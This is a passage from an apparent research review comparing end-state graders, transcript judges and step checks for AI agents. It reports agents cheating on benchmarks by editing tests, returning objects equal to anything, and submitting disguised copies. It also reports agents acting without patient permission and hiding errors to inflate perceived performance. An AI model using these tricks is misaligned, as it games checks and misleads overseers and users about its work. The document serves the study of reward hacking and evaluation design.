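Some cheating is visible in the submitted work, and a better end-state grader could catch it. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told agents to follow the instructions and to stop if a test was wrong, so any pass meant the agent had disobeyed. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed expected value and 54 percent of those with an added contradictory test. On one-function problems with one changed value, it passed only 2.9 percent.

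Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised them. One agent created an object that counted as equal to any text, so that it could match two different expected answers. Another made a function count its own calls and return a different value on the second call.

All of these tricks remain in the final files. A grader could undo edits to the tests by restoring the originals. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero, although performance on the unaltered tasks also fell. The results therefore show weaknesses in particular tests, not the limit proved above. But adding more tests may not fix those weaknesses. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that tests the agent had never seen helped very little in detecting cheating, while a language-model judge did well on clear cases.

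ProgramBench, where agents must rebuild a program without its source code, produces both kinds of violation. Salle and colleagues found 96 runs that broke its rules, including runs on extra tasks where cheating was common. Some submissions contained a thin wrapper that ran the original program, or a disguised copy of it that could pass a check for identical files. A thorough inspection of the files could find these. In other runs, the agent read the original source code online and then wrote its own version, which may leave no trace in the submission.

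Salle and colleagues also rescored runs on two benchmarks, ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, giving zero to every run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task, however many times the software had compacted the agent's context. The rescored results fell from 0.03 below the average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more compactions. This difference between short and long runs doesn't appear in the ordinary scores, though the results don't show that compaction caused the violations, because runs with many compactions are also longer.

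### Re-grading successful runs

Several studies have checked how agents behaved during runs that a benchmark counted as successes. Their estimates vary widely, largely because the studies define violations differently.

The highest rates of flawed successes come from *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), which used GPT-5 to judge τ-bench runs by three models against six requirements. Between 27 and 78 percent of the successful runs failed at least one requirement. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded 68 percent of the time and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61 percent. When only successes that met all six requirements counted, Mistral's rate fell to 16 percent and Kimi's to 27 percent. The researchers read all 131 successes that GPT-5 had flagged on the airline tasks and confirmed about 95 percent of them, but this check can't measure how many violations GPT-5 missed.

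Four of the six requirements concern what the agent told the customer, such as whether it described the refund policy correctly. A comparison of databases can't detect a false statement that changes no data, but it can often detect a forbidden change to the data. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) focused on such changes and found far fewer violations. Only 10 of 189 successful runs on τ²-bench's airline tasks broke a rule, and only 1 of 152 did when a gate checked the agent's actions. According to the paper, few successful runs break a rule because a forbidden change often makes the final database wrong, so the run fails.

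This overlap depends on the model and the task. In other runs the paper cites on the same airline tasks, 17 of an undefended model's 98 successes broke a rule. On AgentDojo, another benchmark for agents that use tools, 71 of 570 successful training runs contained a violation. In 26 of those 71, the forbidden action was the change the task requested, so the agent could not have both succeeded and complied. A developer who trained a model on every successful run would also train it on these violations.

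Some violations matter little. Sharma and colleagues describe an airline agent that correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings and got a perfect score from τ²-bench. Their own checker flagged the agent for writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, for remarking that the new itinerary made more sense, and for not looking up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. Only the last seems likely to cause harm, since a cancellation can fail without an error message.

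The rules in BABA-Bench have higher stakes. Its 47 simulated cases are based on real ones in which an advocate helped a patient get care or equipment. A program checks each action as the agent takes it, including whether the agent has the necessary permission and evidence. Fourteen models completed 1,974 runs, of which 921 reached every required outcome. In 254 of those 921 (28 percent), the agent broke at least one rule, most often by acting without permission.

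In one case, a patient needed a mobility scooter and allowed the agent to contact his primary care office. The agent then booked an assessment at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and claimed that his consent covered the booking. The appointment was the right one, so checking the outcome would not have revealed the violation. The program could detect it because it records which permissions the agent has at each moment. This record serves the same purpose as the state of a reward machine.

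Successful runs with a violation took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for clean ones, so the agents weren't breaking rules to save time. The first permission failure typically came 42 percent of the way through a run, so the violations didn't come only from agents rushing at the end.

### Checking how the agent got there

PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours on one processor to train a small language model, then scores the trained model on a standard benchmark. An agent could raise the score by training on the test questions or by submitting a different model, and the score alone wouldn't show either. PostTrainBench therefore has a language model check for both, and Salle and colleagues left the flagged runs out of their main results.

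Designers can also have the environment record violations. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) places detectable shortcuts in its tasks and raises a flag when an agent gains access to a hidden solution or reads the tests. Every flag corresponds to a real access, but agents may cheat in ways the benchmark doesn't monitor, so its figures are lower bounds on cheating.

A third approach is to remove the opportunity to cheat. If no agent can reach the official fix, no run can copy it, and the grader doesn't have to tell copied fixes from honest ones. Luo and colleagues blocked access to one task's version history and confirmed that the recorded exploit no longer worked, but one of seven new runs still read the protected material from another copy on the machine. On a different task, they cut off the internet after three models had downloaded a reference description of a robot. Fable 5 then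 solved the task honestly in one of three attempts, and the other models failed every time.

Removing the opportunity to break a rule works for rules against copying, but not for many others. An agent that arranges medical care must be able to contact clinics, so the designer can't prevent it from contacting the wrong one without deciding in advance which ones are right.

### What a transcript leaves out

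Judges that read the whole transcript have the same kind of limit, because they cannot distinguish two runs that have the same transcript but different effects on the world. Suppose an agent runs a clean-up script that was already on a server, and the script prints only "done". On one server it deletes temporary files, and on another it also deletes customer records. The transcripts are identical, but a check of the final database would find the missing records. An end-state grader can therefore catch some failures that a transcript judge must miss.

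Transcripts may also omit the agent's reasons. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural audit can't detect flawed reasoning that happens to produce the right output. On ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues found runs in which the agent seemed to reproduce the original program's structure and file names from its training data. This required no internet access, so the log showed no forbidden download, and the judge had to infer copying from the resemblance.

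Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe this problem formally. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare runs and a learning algorithm infers a reward from their choices. The agent sees the full state of the environment, but the evaluator sees only observations O(h) of a run h. From these, the evaluator forms a belief B about which run took place. If G(h) is the true return, the return that the evaluator perceives is

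G_obs(h) = Σ B(h′ | O(h)) G(h′),

where the sum covers all possible runs h′. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and observations that depend only on the state, training favours policies that maximise the average of G_obs and not of G. Runs that look the same receive the same value. An end-state grader fits this description too, as an evaluator who observes nothing until the last step.

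Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The following numbers are not from the paper. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failed one −5, and leaving the system alone 0. If attempts succeed 30 percent of the time, an attempt is worth 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 5 = −1.7 on average, so the assistant should leave the system alone. A user who sees an empty log thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the assistant did nothing and a 20 percent chance that it hid a failure, so they value the empty log at 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 5 = −1.

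| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system alone | 0 | −1 |
| Tries, and shows any error | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Tries, and hides any error | −1.7 | 1.1 |

When the user sees only part of what happened, training on their judgements favours making an attempt and hiding any errors. The partial view affects the assistant's actions as well as its honesty, because it would have left the system alone if it couldn't hide errors.

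Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy makes its performance look better than it is. They also define overjustification, in which an agent sacrifices true performance to make a good impression, and give an example in which it fills the log with unnecessary detail. They prove that if a policy maximises perceived return but is not truly optimal, it shows at least one of these faults.

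An evaluator who knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would not make this mistake. If the assistant always tries and hides errors, an empty log always means failure, and this evaluator would value it at −5. Real evaluators rarely know the policy so well. Lang and colleagues also ask whether a learning algorithm that knew the evaluator's beliefs could correct for them. Sometimes this recovers the true return up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. In other cases, the feedback is consistent with several different returns, and choosing the wrong one can lead to a policy whose true return is arbitrarily far below the best.

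### The case for grading results

End-state grading remains common because tests take little compute to run, normally give the same result each time, and require no judgement about the agent's motives. The agent's explanations also can't change a test result, but they may sway a model that judges the transcript. When Zhong and colleagues gave language models the transcripts of agents that had cheated on the altered SWE-bench tasks, the models detected only 42 to 65 percent of the cheating. In one case, the task was to stop using outdated option names, but the altered test required an outdated one. The agent kept the old name and described this as "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted the explanation.

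Many goals depend only on the result. Someone who wants a bug fixed usually doesn't care what order the agent read the files in, and a judge that checks for a particular route may penalise a better one. But end-state graders can make a similar mistake. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks in which the agent took a legitimate route that the task's designer had not listed, and the database check failed it for making any change at all.

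Checking every step also takes more work, and false alarms add up, as they do when a judge reads a transcript in parts. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) notes that a single false alarm can flag a clean run of about 15 tool calls. BABA-Bench shows that checks on the agent's actions can be as objective as tests, since no language model decides the grade. But experts had to specify the rules for each case, and the grade leaves out 134 rules of conduct that couldn't be checked by a program.

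Developers can combine graders by using tests for the result and giving zero to any run in which a separate check finds a violation. The harder the task, the more violations that check must catch. In the example above, honest attempts pass 60 percent of the time and copying always passes. If the check detects copying with probability d and never raises a false alarm, copying gets an average reward of 1 − d, so honest attempts score higher on average only if d is above 0.4. On a task where honest attempts succeed only 10 percent of the time, the check would have to catch more than 90 percent of the copying.
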